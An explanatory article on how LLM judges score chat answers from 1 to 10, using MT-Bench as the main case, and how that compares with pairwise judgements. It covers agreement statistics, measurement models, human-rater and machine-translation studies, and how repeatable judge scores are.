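# Single-answer grading of chat models from 1 to 10: how reliable the scores are and how they compare with pairwise judgements

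## What is single-answer grading?

Single-answer grading measures how well a chat model answers questions. A second language model, the judge, reads one answer at a time and gives it a score, usually from 1 to 10. The chat model's overall score is the average across many answers. Papers also call this method pointwise, absolute or direct scoring. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A model's result is then its win rate, the share of its comparisons it wins. Single-answer grading became common in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of test questions that comes with ready-made prompts for the judge.

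In a pairwise comparison, the judge only has to rank two answers, whereas single-answer grading needs scores that mean the same thing from one answer to the next. People who quote these scores usually also assume that an answer graded 7 would get a 7 on another day or from another judge.

### Why a model does the grading

Many tests of language models before 2023 were easy to mark. MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions, so a short program can check the chosen letter. Chat answers are harder to mark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a multiple-choice question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds and then follows up with "How does it affect my daily life? Give 3 examples." The follow-up has many good answers, so a program can't mark it by checking a letter.

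Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE do not help much, because they count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and two good answers to an open question may share very few. Zheng and colleagues treat human judgement as the gold standard, but it is slow and costs money. They paid their raters, mostly graduate students, $20 for every 20 questions, and each new model needs a new round of rating.

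So they tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a stand-in for human judges. They reasoned that such models might already share people's preferences, because developers often train them on feedback about which answers people prefer. This made the idea plausible but didn't prove it, so they also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people to check it. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with these people about as often as they agreed with one another.

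### How MT-Bench produces a score

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand and aimed for questions hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones. Every question has two turns. In one writing item the user first wants a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then wants it again with every sentence starting with the letter A. A mathematics item gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, asks for f(2), and then asks for an x at which f(x) = 0. (The first answer is 0, so a model that gets it right already holds the answer to the second.)

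The judge grades each turn in a separate call. For the first turn, it sees the question, the answer and an instruction to "act as an impartial judge" and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation, then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets so that a program can find it. For the second turn, the judge sees the whole conversation and focuses on the second answer. Zheng and colleagues chose to show the whole conversation in one prompt after having trouble with comparisons that split the two turns across separate prompts. In one case, a user asked for a plan for "your second example", and GPT-4 looked up the second example in the other assistant's answer.

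The instruction gives the judge only the two ends of the scale and six criteria. The judge has to decide what a 3, a 5 or an 8 should look like and how much weight each criterion gets, because the instruction specifies neither.

Mathematics, reasoning and coding questions are graded differently because they have solutions that a judge can check. The judge also receives a reference answer and considers only correctness and helpfulness. The reference answer is included because Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could be misled by wrong answers when it compared them. For a question about the total price of ten books, GPT-4 calculated the correct $280 when it solved the problem alone, but when it judged a wrong answer of $295, it recalculated the total as $295. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to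 solve the problem before judging cut this to 6, and showing it a reference answer cut it to 3.

GPT-4 wrote those reference answers itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 references for the mathematics and reasoning categories and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Those 15 are used in nearly one in ten of the ratings behind every MT-Bench score that relies on the original files.

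The last step is to average the model's 160 ratings, one for each turn of the 80 two-turn questions, to get its MT-Bench score. Every rating has the same weight, whichever set of criteria the judge applied, so one extra point on one answer raises the final score by about 0.006.

### Comparing two answers instead

MT-Bench also has a pairwise prompt. The judge sees one question and two answers, labelled A and B, and considers the same six criteria. It writes a short comparison and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. The scoring prompt includes none of these warnings. Order and names can only matter when there are two answers, but length can also affect the score of a single answer.

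Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Zheng and colleagues run every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, the result counts as a tie.

Subtracting one answer's score from the other's gives a win, a loss or a tie, as a pairwise judgement does. An answer with an 8 beats one with a 7. MT-Bench's code records a tie when the scores are within 0.1 of each other, so whole-number scores tie only when they are equal. Such a tie may only mean that the ten-point scale is too coarse to separate the answers, whereas a pairwise tie means that the judge rated them equal or changed its verdict when their order was swapped.

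### What each method costs

Single-answer grading is practical because its scores can be reused. Once the judge has graded a model's 160 answers, anyone can compare the result with any other graded model's without calling the judge again. A pairwise verdict applies only to one pair of models, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (20 models form 190 pairs).

| Method | Judge calls for 20 models | Extra calls for a 21st model |
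|---|---|---|
| Score every answer | 20 × 160 = 3,200 | 160 |
| Compare each model with one fixed baseline, both orders | 19 × 160 × 2 = 6,080 | 320 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 190 × 160 × 2 = 60,800 | 6,400 |

Comparing the full set of pairs takes 19 times as many calls as scoring, and the factor grows by one with each model that joins. If one of the 20 models serves as a fixed opponent for the other 19, as in the middle row, pairwise comparison needs less than twice as many calls as scoring, though each call is longer because the prompt holds two answers. MT-Bench's own software offers this option, with GPT-3.5 as the default opponent. The number of calls therefore rules out comparing every model with every other, but it is a much weaker argument against pairwise comparison in general.

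Zheng and colleagues chose single-answer grading for their published results because it is simple and scales, but they warned that scores may miss small differences between two particular models. They also warned that scores may be unstable when the judge changes, since absolute scores are likely to move more than relative verdicts.

### The scores of 2023

GPT-4 graded its own answers along with those of the other models, and gave itself 8.99. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, got 7.94. LLaMA-13B, which Meta had released without any chat training, came last with 2.61. The gaps between these three are wide enough that even an imprecise grading method would show them.

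Five models in the middle of the table, however, score between 6.39 and 6.41 in *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the post in which the research group LMSYS launched MT-Bench. Over 160 ratings, a difference of 0.02 is about three rating points out of more than a thousand. Near the top, GPT-3.5 leads Anthropic's Claude-v1 by 7.94 to 7.90, a margin of six or seven points in total. The first warning was about differences this small, and a ranked table with two decimals hides how small they are.

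LMSYS also broke the averages down by turn. GPT-4 averaged 8.96 on the opening questions and 9.03 on the follow-ups, while Vicuna-7B, a small model that LMSYS trained on conversations shared by ChatGPT users, dropped from 6.69 to 5.30. This drop isn't visible in a single average, so the breakdown is one of the more informative results from the 160 ratings.

It is not always clear what the scores measure, because models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained several versions of Vicuna-7B on different amounts of data. The version trained on only 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95, and the one trained on the full set of about 257,000 conversation segments scored 6.00, but their MMLU scores were 37.3 and 47.1. The researchers concluded that a small, good dataset can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 scores highly, without adding much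 knowledge. They recommended reporting both GPT-4's scores and results on benchmarks such as MMLU.

### MT-Bench in 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 scored 8.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which left only about one point for better models to gain, and the models of 2026 are far stronger. Researchers still use MT-Bench, but mostly for purposes other than ranking the best models.

One use of single-answer grading is to check whether a change to a model has helped or hurt. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports MT-Bench scores for models that answer with and without an assigned persona, such as an expert in some field. The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the listed criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity, without the original prompt's creativity and level of detail. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which tests a method of fine-tuning models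 on preference data, keeps the 1–10 scale but has the judge give only the number, without the explanation that the original judge had to write first.

Both choices are reasonable for comparing models within one paper, where every model is graded with the same judge and prompt. But they mean that "MT-Bench score" no longer refers to a single measurement. A 7.9 given by Qwen3-32B and the 7.94 that GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 in 2023 come from different judges with different instructions, so the second of the 2023 warnings applies to comparing them.

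Other researchers use MT-Bench to test the judges instead of the chat models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, used it with five other benchmarks to study how people and models use scales of different lengths. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, had seven newer judges grade 960 MT-Bench answers on the ten-point scale, once with 10 as the best mark and once with 1 as the best. The 80 questions are also used without grading, as one of six parts of Spec-Bench, a test of how fast a system generates text. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) uses them this way.

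Krumdick and colleagues list MT-Bench and the later AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench as commonly used benchmarks that rely on a judge model. Some newer tests with similar names have dropped the 1–10 score. *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long medical conversations, reports the percentage of correct answers, and GPT-4.1 reaches 38.75% when people do the grading. This percentage is easier to interpret than a score of 7, but it requires questions with right and wrong answers.

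### How to measure agreement

Calling scores reliable means claiming that two sets of judgements agree, whether they come from two runs of one judge, two judges, or a judge and a person. Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the same data can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

The simplest measure of agreement is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one of each type, agree on a randomly chosen question. The result depends heavily on how ties are treated. Suppose a judge and a person each compare ten pairs of answers. In six pairs both name a winner, and they choose the same one five times. In the other four at least one of them declares a tie, and their verdicts match once. They agree on 60% of all ten pairs but 83% of the six without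 ties. Random guessing would produce 33% agreement with ties included, since there are three possible verdicts, and 50% with ties excluded.

Percentage agreement has another quirk, which Zheng and colleagues point out themselves. A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, simply by siding with the majority. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement among them is one third, while a judge that votes A agrees with two thirds of them. A higher figure for the judge is therefore no evidence that it judges better than a person.

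Cohen's kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. If raters agree 80% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

For scores and rankings, rank correlation is more common. It measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of items on which the lists agree and disagree. Four models form six pairs, so if two leaderboards agree on the order of five pairs and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Kim and colleagues use a version that adjusts for ties. Spearman's correlation compares the items' positions in the two lists. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation uses the scores themselves,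 but it too ignores any constant difference between two raters. It equals 1 whenever one set of scores is a rising straight-line function of the other.

That blind spot is the reason for the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which measures agreement in the numbers themselves. Li and colleagues prefer it to the ordinary correlation because the latter misses shifts in calibration, that is, in what a given number stands for. The calculation splits the variation in a table of scores into three parts. Let I stand for the variation between answers, R for the variation between raters, and E for whatever remains, each expressed as a mean square (a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom). With n answers and k raters, the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater is

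ICC = (I − E) ÷ (I + (k − 1) × E + (k/n) × (R − E))

The value is high when most of the variation comes from real differences between the answers. It falls when raters disagree at random, which raises E, or when one rater is stricter than another, which raises R.

A small example shows the difference. Judge X scores three answers 6, 7 and 8, and judge Y scores the same answers 8, 9 and 10. Y is always two points higher, so the ordinary and rank correlations are both 1. For the ICC, the overall mean is 8 and the three answers average 7, 8 and 9. Their squared deviations add up to 2, and multiplying by the number of judges, 2, and dividing by n − 1 = 2 gives I = 2. The judges average 7 and 9. Their squared deviations also add up to 2, and multiplying by the number of answers, 3, and dividing by k − 1 = 1 gives R = 6. The differences between answers and between judges account for all the variation,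 so E = 0.

ICC = 2 ÷ (2 + (2/3) × 6) = 2 ÷ 6 = 1/3

The consistency version of the ICC leaves out the term for differences between raters, and in this example it equals 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both versions, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value shows that raters differ systematically. Among judge models, this difference is in severity, meaning that one judge tends to score everything lower than another.

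The ICC can also mislead, because it depends on how much the answers differ. Suppose X gives 2, 5 and 8 and Y gives 4, 7 and 10. Y still scores every answer two points higher than X, but I rises to 18 and the ICC to 18 ÷ 22, about 0.82. The ICC rises because the same two-point gap matters less when the answers are further apart. A high ICC on a mix of very good and very bad answers may therefore be a poor guide to reliability on a set of strong models whose answers are all much alike.

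How much severity matters depends on how the scores are used. In the first example, X and Y rank the three answers identically, so either judge alone would do for choosing the best one. But if one table combines scores from both judges, X's 8 for the third answer ranks below Y's 9 for the second, although both judges think the third answer is better.

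## When should scores and comparisons agree?

A judge that gives one answer an 8 and another a 7 might be expected to prefer the first when it sees both together. Whether it does depends largely on how far apart the answers are, and a simple measurement model shows why. Suppose every answer has a quality, a number on the judge's scale that need not be whole. When the judge grades the answer, its severity shifts that number, random noise shifts it again, and the judge rounds the result:

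score = round(quality − severity + noise)

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reports only which answer looks better. It picks A when

quality of A − quality of B + noise > 0

and B otherwise. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, use the same two equations, without severity and rounding, to study human raters. The model leaves out position bias. It also treats quality as a single number, although a judge may weigh accuracy and style differently once it has a second answer to look at.

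### Ties, severity and noise

Rounding to whole numbers creates ties, so answers with qualities of 7.6 and 8.3 both get an 8, although a noise-free comparison would favour the second. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference, since 7.4 and 7.6 become 7 and 8. If two answers are less than one point apart and equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, the chance that rounding makes them tie is one minus the gap. A gap of 0.7 gives a tie 30% of the time, and a gap of 0.2 gives one 80%.

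When one judge grades both answers, the judge's severity cancels out because it lowers both scores by the same amount. It doesn't cancel out when the scores come from different judges, as with X and Y earlier. Rounding can also stop it from cancelling exactly, even with a single judge. Scores of 7.6 and 8.3 both round to 8, but a judge who is stricter by 0.2 would give 7.4 and 8.1, which round to 7 and 8, so the tie disappears. A judge's severity may also drift. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) lists raters' changing tendencies to mark high or low among the calibration problems that comparisons avoid.

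Noise affects scores more than direct comparisons, because the difference between two scores contains the noise of two gradings. If each grading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Suppose A is half a point better than B. Before rounding, A scores higher about 64% of the time. After rounding, A scores higher in about 50% of cases, the two tie in 26%, and B scores higher in 24%. A would win 69% of direct comparisons if their noise had a standard deviation of 1 point.

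If the noise in the comparison is independent of the noise in the scores, the two methods agree on only 42% of such pairs and contradict each other on 32%. The scores tie on the rest. So even an unbiased judge can produce many contradictions when the answers are close. With a gap of three points, the same calculation gives agreement on about 96% of pairs.

The model doesn't guarantee that comparing is less noisy than scoring. If a judge compares two answers by silently grading each one and picking the higher grade, the comparison carries the noise of both gradings, and its only advantage is that it avoids rounding. Comparing helps more when the errors are shared. A judge that misreads a question may underrate both answers equally, and that error cancels when it judges them together. If the errors on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the comparison falls from 1.41 points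 to 1. (An error that the judge repeats in every separate grading of the same question cancels too.)

### Turning comparisons into a scale

A single comparison gives only an order, but the results of many comparisons can show how far apart the items are. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out a way to do this in 1927 and called it the law of comparative judgement. In Thurstone's account, an item does not look equally good every time someone judges it; its perceived value varies around an average, following a normal curve. In the simplest version, known as Case V, the values of all items vary equally and independently, and the probability that A beats B is

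P(A beats B) = Φ((quality of A − quality of B) ÷ σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Inverting the formula converts win rates into distances between items. If A wins half the time, the two items are equal. If A wins 69% of the time, it is half a σ better, and if it wins 84% of the time, it is one σ better.

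Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952 starts by giving each item a positive strength p:

P(A beats B) = p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If A beats B three times out of four, A has three times B's strength. If B beats C two times out of three, B has twice C's strength. A is then six times as strong as C, so the model predicts that A will beat C six times out of seven, even if nobody has compared them. Taking the logarithm of the strengths turns these ratios into distances, and the model then looks much like Thurstone's, but with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. With real data, people usually look for the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

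Both statistical models need comparisons that link all the items, directly or through other items. The scales they produce have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every item's quality changes no prediction. A ranking built from comparisons therefore can't show whether all the chat models are good or all are poor, though a score can if its scale is calibrated.

The distances also come entirely from variation in the verdicts. If A wins every comparison with B, the best-fitting strength ratio is infinite, because the data place no upper limit on the gap between them. When chat models are compared, some of the variation is noise in the judge, and some occurs because A is better on some questions and B on others.

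### Why average scores and win rates can disagree

Noise and rounding errors shrink when a benchmark averages over many questions, so scores and comparisons should agree more closely on model rankings than on single answers. But an average score and a win rate summarise results differently, so they can rank two models in opposite orders even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

Suppose model B scores 7 on each of ten questions, while model A scores 8 on seven of them and 3 on the other three. If every pairwise verdict matches the scores, A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its average score is 6.5, half a point below B's. A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead, with 7/3 times B's strength, because it uses only wins and losses.

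A model's win rate depends on how many questions it wins, not on the size of each win. Its average changes with every point gained or lost, so in this example A's three bad answers outweigh its seven narrow wins. The win rate is more useful to someone who wants the model that usually gives the better answer. The average is more useful to someone who worries about bad failures, provided that the judge's points are evenly spaced. If the judge had given A's three bad answers a 6 instead of a 3, A would average 7.4 and lead on both measures. Its win rate would still be 70%, because the order of the scores on each question would not change.

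When the score differences between two models are spread symmetrically around their average, the model with the higher average score also wins at least half the comparisons. A model can therefore have the higher average and win fewer than half only if the differences are lopsided.

With three models, win rates can even form a circle. Suppose A, B and C score 8, 7 and 6 on one question, 6, 8 and 7 on a second, and 7, 6 and 8 on a third. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three questions, although all three models average 7.

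### What studies of human raters found

The model does not determine whether comparing is less noisy than scoring. Researchers have studied this question in people for much longer than in language models. Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 participants to a scoring or comparison version of the same questions. The scorers typed a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the comparers chose which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

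| Task | Error when comparing | Error from scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
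| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing items had a lower error than scoring them in all seven tasks, though the margin for taglines was only two percentage points. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means disagreement between participants. Comparing was also faster, partly because one choice covered two items. If people compared items by first scoring each one in their heads, their direct comparisons should have been no more accurate than comparisons derived from scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare this way.

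A later analysis, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), tested six Mechanical Turk experiments for differences between direct comparisons and comparisons derived from scores. Evidence of a difference was stronger in the more subjective tasks, such as rating taglines. Judging chat answers is often subjective too, so the result is relevant here, although the raters were human.

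A comparison is less noisy than a score but carries less information, because it has only two possible outcomes. Shah and colleagues therefore also checked which method recovered the true values better when they combined five raters' answers. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, the errors were almost equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons recovered the order better in all three tasks tested this way.

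Their theory similarly suggests that the better choice depends on how noisy each method is, because the error shrinks at the same rate for both as the number of judgements grows. The upper and lower bounds on the comparison error are too far apart to give a practical threshold for choosing a method. The researchers recommend first measuring the noise on a few items with known answers.

*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) compares two ways of measuring how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases are. For the rating scale, twenty people rated each term from −4 to 4, a nine-point scale. For best–worst scaling, a form of comparison, raters saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, which settles the order of five of the six possible pairs. A term's best–worst score is the share of times raters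 picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative.

Both methods used the same total number of annotations. To measure reliability, the researchers split the annotations randomly into two halves and correlated the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. The difference was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best–worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

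The study also asked raters to rate the same 180 terms again, minutes or days later, and 37% of their ratings changed, by an average of 1.27 points. These results favour comparisons, but one best–worst annotation requires reading four terms instead of one, so an equal number of annotations doesn't mean equal effort. Split-half reliability also measures only how repeatable a result is, so a reliable result can still be wrong.

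### How machine translation moved from ranking to scoring

Machine translation has the longest record of people using both methods. Its main yearly evaluation, WMT, began human evaluation in 2006 with five-point scales for fluency (how natural a translation sounds) and adequacy (how much of the meaning it keeps). *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) compared these scales with direct ranking. More than 100 people took part, and each screen showed up to five translations of the same sentence. The researchers also converted the scores into rankings to compare the two methods directly.

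| Type of judgement | Agreement between raters | Kappa between raters | Kappa when a rater repeats a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1–5 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy, 1–5 | 38% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Order derived from fluency | 52% | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Order derived from adequacy | 54% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Direct ranking of sentences | 58% | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Direct ranking had the highest agreement, but agreement on the scores rose partway to that level when they were converted into rankings. Some of the disagreement about scores was therefore about what a 3 or a 4 means. The instructions assigned a 4 for "most" of the meaning and a 3 for "much" of it, which is a vague distinction. Ranking was also faster, taking 20 seconds per sentence compared with 26 for the two scores together. Because the scorers saw several translations at once, the study probably understates the problems of grading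 one answer alone.

Ranking was WMT's official method from 2008 to 2016, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), but raters were not very consistent even when they only had to say which of two translations was better (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2012). Rankings also don't show how much better one translation is, as *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) notes. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) explains the later move to scores by the fact that comparing every pair takes too many judgements when there are many systems.

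In 2016 WMT tried both methods. Researchers ranked up to five translations at a time, while paid workers on Mechanical Turk scored one translation at a time from 0 to 100, a method called direct assessment. Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2016), in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*, wanted each translation judged alone because a system's result could depend on which other translations it was shown with. To remove differences in severity, they subtracted each worker's average from that worker's scores and divided by the standard deviation. They also discarded about half of the adequacy scores because the workers who gave them had not reliably given lower scores to deliberately damaged translations.

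For the seven language pairs tested, the correlation between the two sets of system results ranged from 0.92 to 0.997. Two neighbouring systems swapped places even for Czech to English, where the correlation was 0.997. Each system's score there was an average of about 2,800 ratings, so the result shows that heavily averaged and filtered scores can reproduce a ranking, but not that one score is as reliable as one comparison.

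Scoring also took less time than ranking. *Direct Assessment* (Graham, 2016) estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per submitted system, while scoring 500 translations took about two and a half. Direct assessment became the official method in 2017. Later, as machine translation improved, it sometimes placed good human translations below machine output.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each text in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two without marking errors. A formula turned the error marks into scores. Agreement between translators, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance), was lowest when they saw one translation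 at a time. For English to German, it rose from 0.23 with separate marking to 0.36 with side-by-side marking, but only to 0.24 when translators chose the better translation without scoring.

Separate scores tied in about 7% of cases, while direct choices tied in 16% to 19%. These rates are compatible with the measurement model because error-based scores are much finer than whole numbers from 1 to 10, so rounding causes few ties. Noise can also give two equally good translations different scores. The translators often marked an error in one translation and missed the same error in another. A low tie rate can therefore reflect noise as well as precision.

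The three methods still put nine of the ten system pairs in the same order, and in the tenth the direct choices showed no statistically significant difference. The methods agreed much less often on individual passages, where separate scores and direct choices matched about 55% of the time with ties included. The translators did the separate scoring in 2023 and the rest in 2024, so some of the differences may be due to the time between them.

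Raters can also give scores while seeing several answers at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations from 0% to 100%, with one to four translations on the screen. Going from one translation to three cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Other measures improved less clearly. The average difference between a rater's first and repeated scores was 9.7 points with one translation on the screen, 14.1 with two and 10.5 with three.

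The other translations shown alongside a translation had a very small but consistent effect on its score, and a better one tended to lower it. The ranking also changed a little, with the human translation coming fifth of ten when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four.

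## Does a judge give the same answer the same score twice?

A judge may score the same answer differently when the same prompt is run again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The score may also change when the prompt is reworded, even if the judge is consistent under each wording. Consistency in one case is only weak evidence of consistency in the other. For example, a judge could give an answer an 8 fifty times in a row, then a 6 when the instruction is rephrased.

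The amount of randomness depends on a setting called temperature. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. At temperature 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more strongly, and at 0 the software always picks the likeliest. If a judge gives "8" a probability of 60% and "9" a probability of 40%, it will answer 9 in about 40% of runs at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical results, because hosting companies process many requests together, which can cause tiny differences in the arithmetic that change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely.

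### Fifty gradings of each answer

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how repeatable both kinds of judgement are on 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer from 1 to 10 50 times and compared every pair 50 times, all at temperature 1. Both judges are small OpenAI models, from 2024 and 2025, so the results cover one company's cheaper models and none of the current ones.

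| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that departed from the most common verdict | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| The same at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| Questions where more than 20% departed | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| ICC of the repeated scores | 0.575 | 0.774 |
| Average gap between the two answers' mean scores | 0.19 points | 0.36 points |

Pairwise verdicts differed from the most common verdict in 13.6% of runs on average, but few questions were near that average. In the question-by-question results, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 14. The least consistent result was on a reasoning question, where GPT-4.1-mini departed from its most common verdict, a tie, in 56% of runs. Pure guessing among the three possible verdicts would give about 67%, so 56% is better than an even split, although Yagubyan calls it worse.

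These figures include position bias as well as random variation, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers from run to run. A judge that always picked the first answer would depart from its majority verdict about half the time without any randomness of its own. Position bias may also affect the temperature-zero results, which cover only comparisons, with ten runs each. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one of them half the runs departed from the majority. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the hosting service's arithmetic, but if the order still varied, position bias would explain it at least as well.

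### Why high scores lower the ICC

Yagubyan treated each of the 50 runs as a separate rater and calculated the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single run's scores. Across both judges, 55% of the variation in scores came from differences between answers and 45% from rerunning the judge. This is usually classed as poor to moderate reliability.

The choice of answers explains much of it. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On a scale that stops at 10, answers this good have little room to differ, and the ICC falls when they don't. The reported variances show how strong the effect is. Rerunning the judge contributed a variance of about 0.36 and the answers contributed about 0.44, which gives

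0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.36) = 0.55

If the answers had ranged more widely, with a standard deviation of 2 points and thus a variance of 4, the same noise would have given 4 ÷ 4.36, or about 0.92. (The noise would probably be somewhat larger in the middle of the scale, because an answer with a 10 can't go any higher.)

The standard deviation of the noise is therefore more informative than the ICC. It was about 0.6 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.2 points. That is small enough to tell a 3 from a 9, but strong models' answers may all score between 8 and 10, and the low ICC correctly indicates that single scores don't reliably distinguish answers in that range.

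### The gap between scores and verdicts

Yagubyan claims that the judges picked winners in comparisons although their own scores barely differed. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a judge to choose can produce a winner even when the judge's preference is weak or nonexistent.

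The data support the weaker conclusion that the judges' scores contained some preference, which a judge that sees both answers at once may detect more reliably. The significance test measured whether GPT-4o's answers scored higher than GPT-4o-mini's across all 29 questions, so clear wins in opposite directions would cancel out. The gaps on single questions are small, but each rests on 50 scorings per answer, so its standard error is only about 0.12 points. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.1. The judge also didn't have to pick a winner, since the prompt allowed a tie.

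With 0.6 points of noise in each score and a true gap of 0.36, scoring each answer once would put the pair in the wrong order about a third of the time, before the scores are rounded. The pairwise verdict differed from the majority verdict in about one run in seven, even though the order of the answers changed between runs. This rough comparison suggests that, for close, high-scoring answers, pairwise judgements are more repeatable than the difference between two single scores, but the experiment can't show that the repeated verdicts were right.

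### Other judges and other temperatures

A much larger test of scores also gave mixed results. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open-weight judges score the answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each at temperature 0.7, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. They checked how often a single score matched the judge's most frequent score for that answer. The most consistent judges, with about 70 billion parameters, matched it 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent, with 7 or 8 billion, only 40–50%. Bunched scores can lower the ICC, but they raise this measure, so a judge that gave every answer an 8 would score 100%. Several of these judges bunched their scores near the top, and some averaged between 7 and 8 even for the answers that the dataset marks as worse.

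Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can also score the same answer inconsistently. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested two of them, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, alongside the conventional Llama 3.1 70B. Each judge ran three times at temperature 0.6. When scoring news summaries from 1 to 5, the reasoning models were fairly consistent on coherence and factual accuracy but very inconsistent on fluency. The fluency result may be partly due to the measure of consistency, Krippendorff's alpha, which, like the ICC, can be low simply because nearly all the items deserve the same score.

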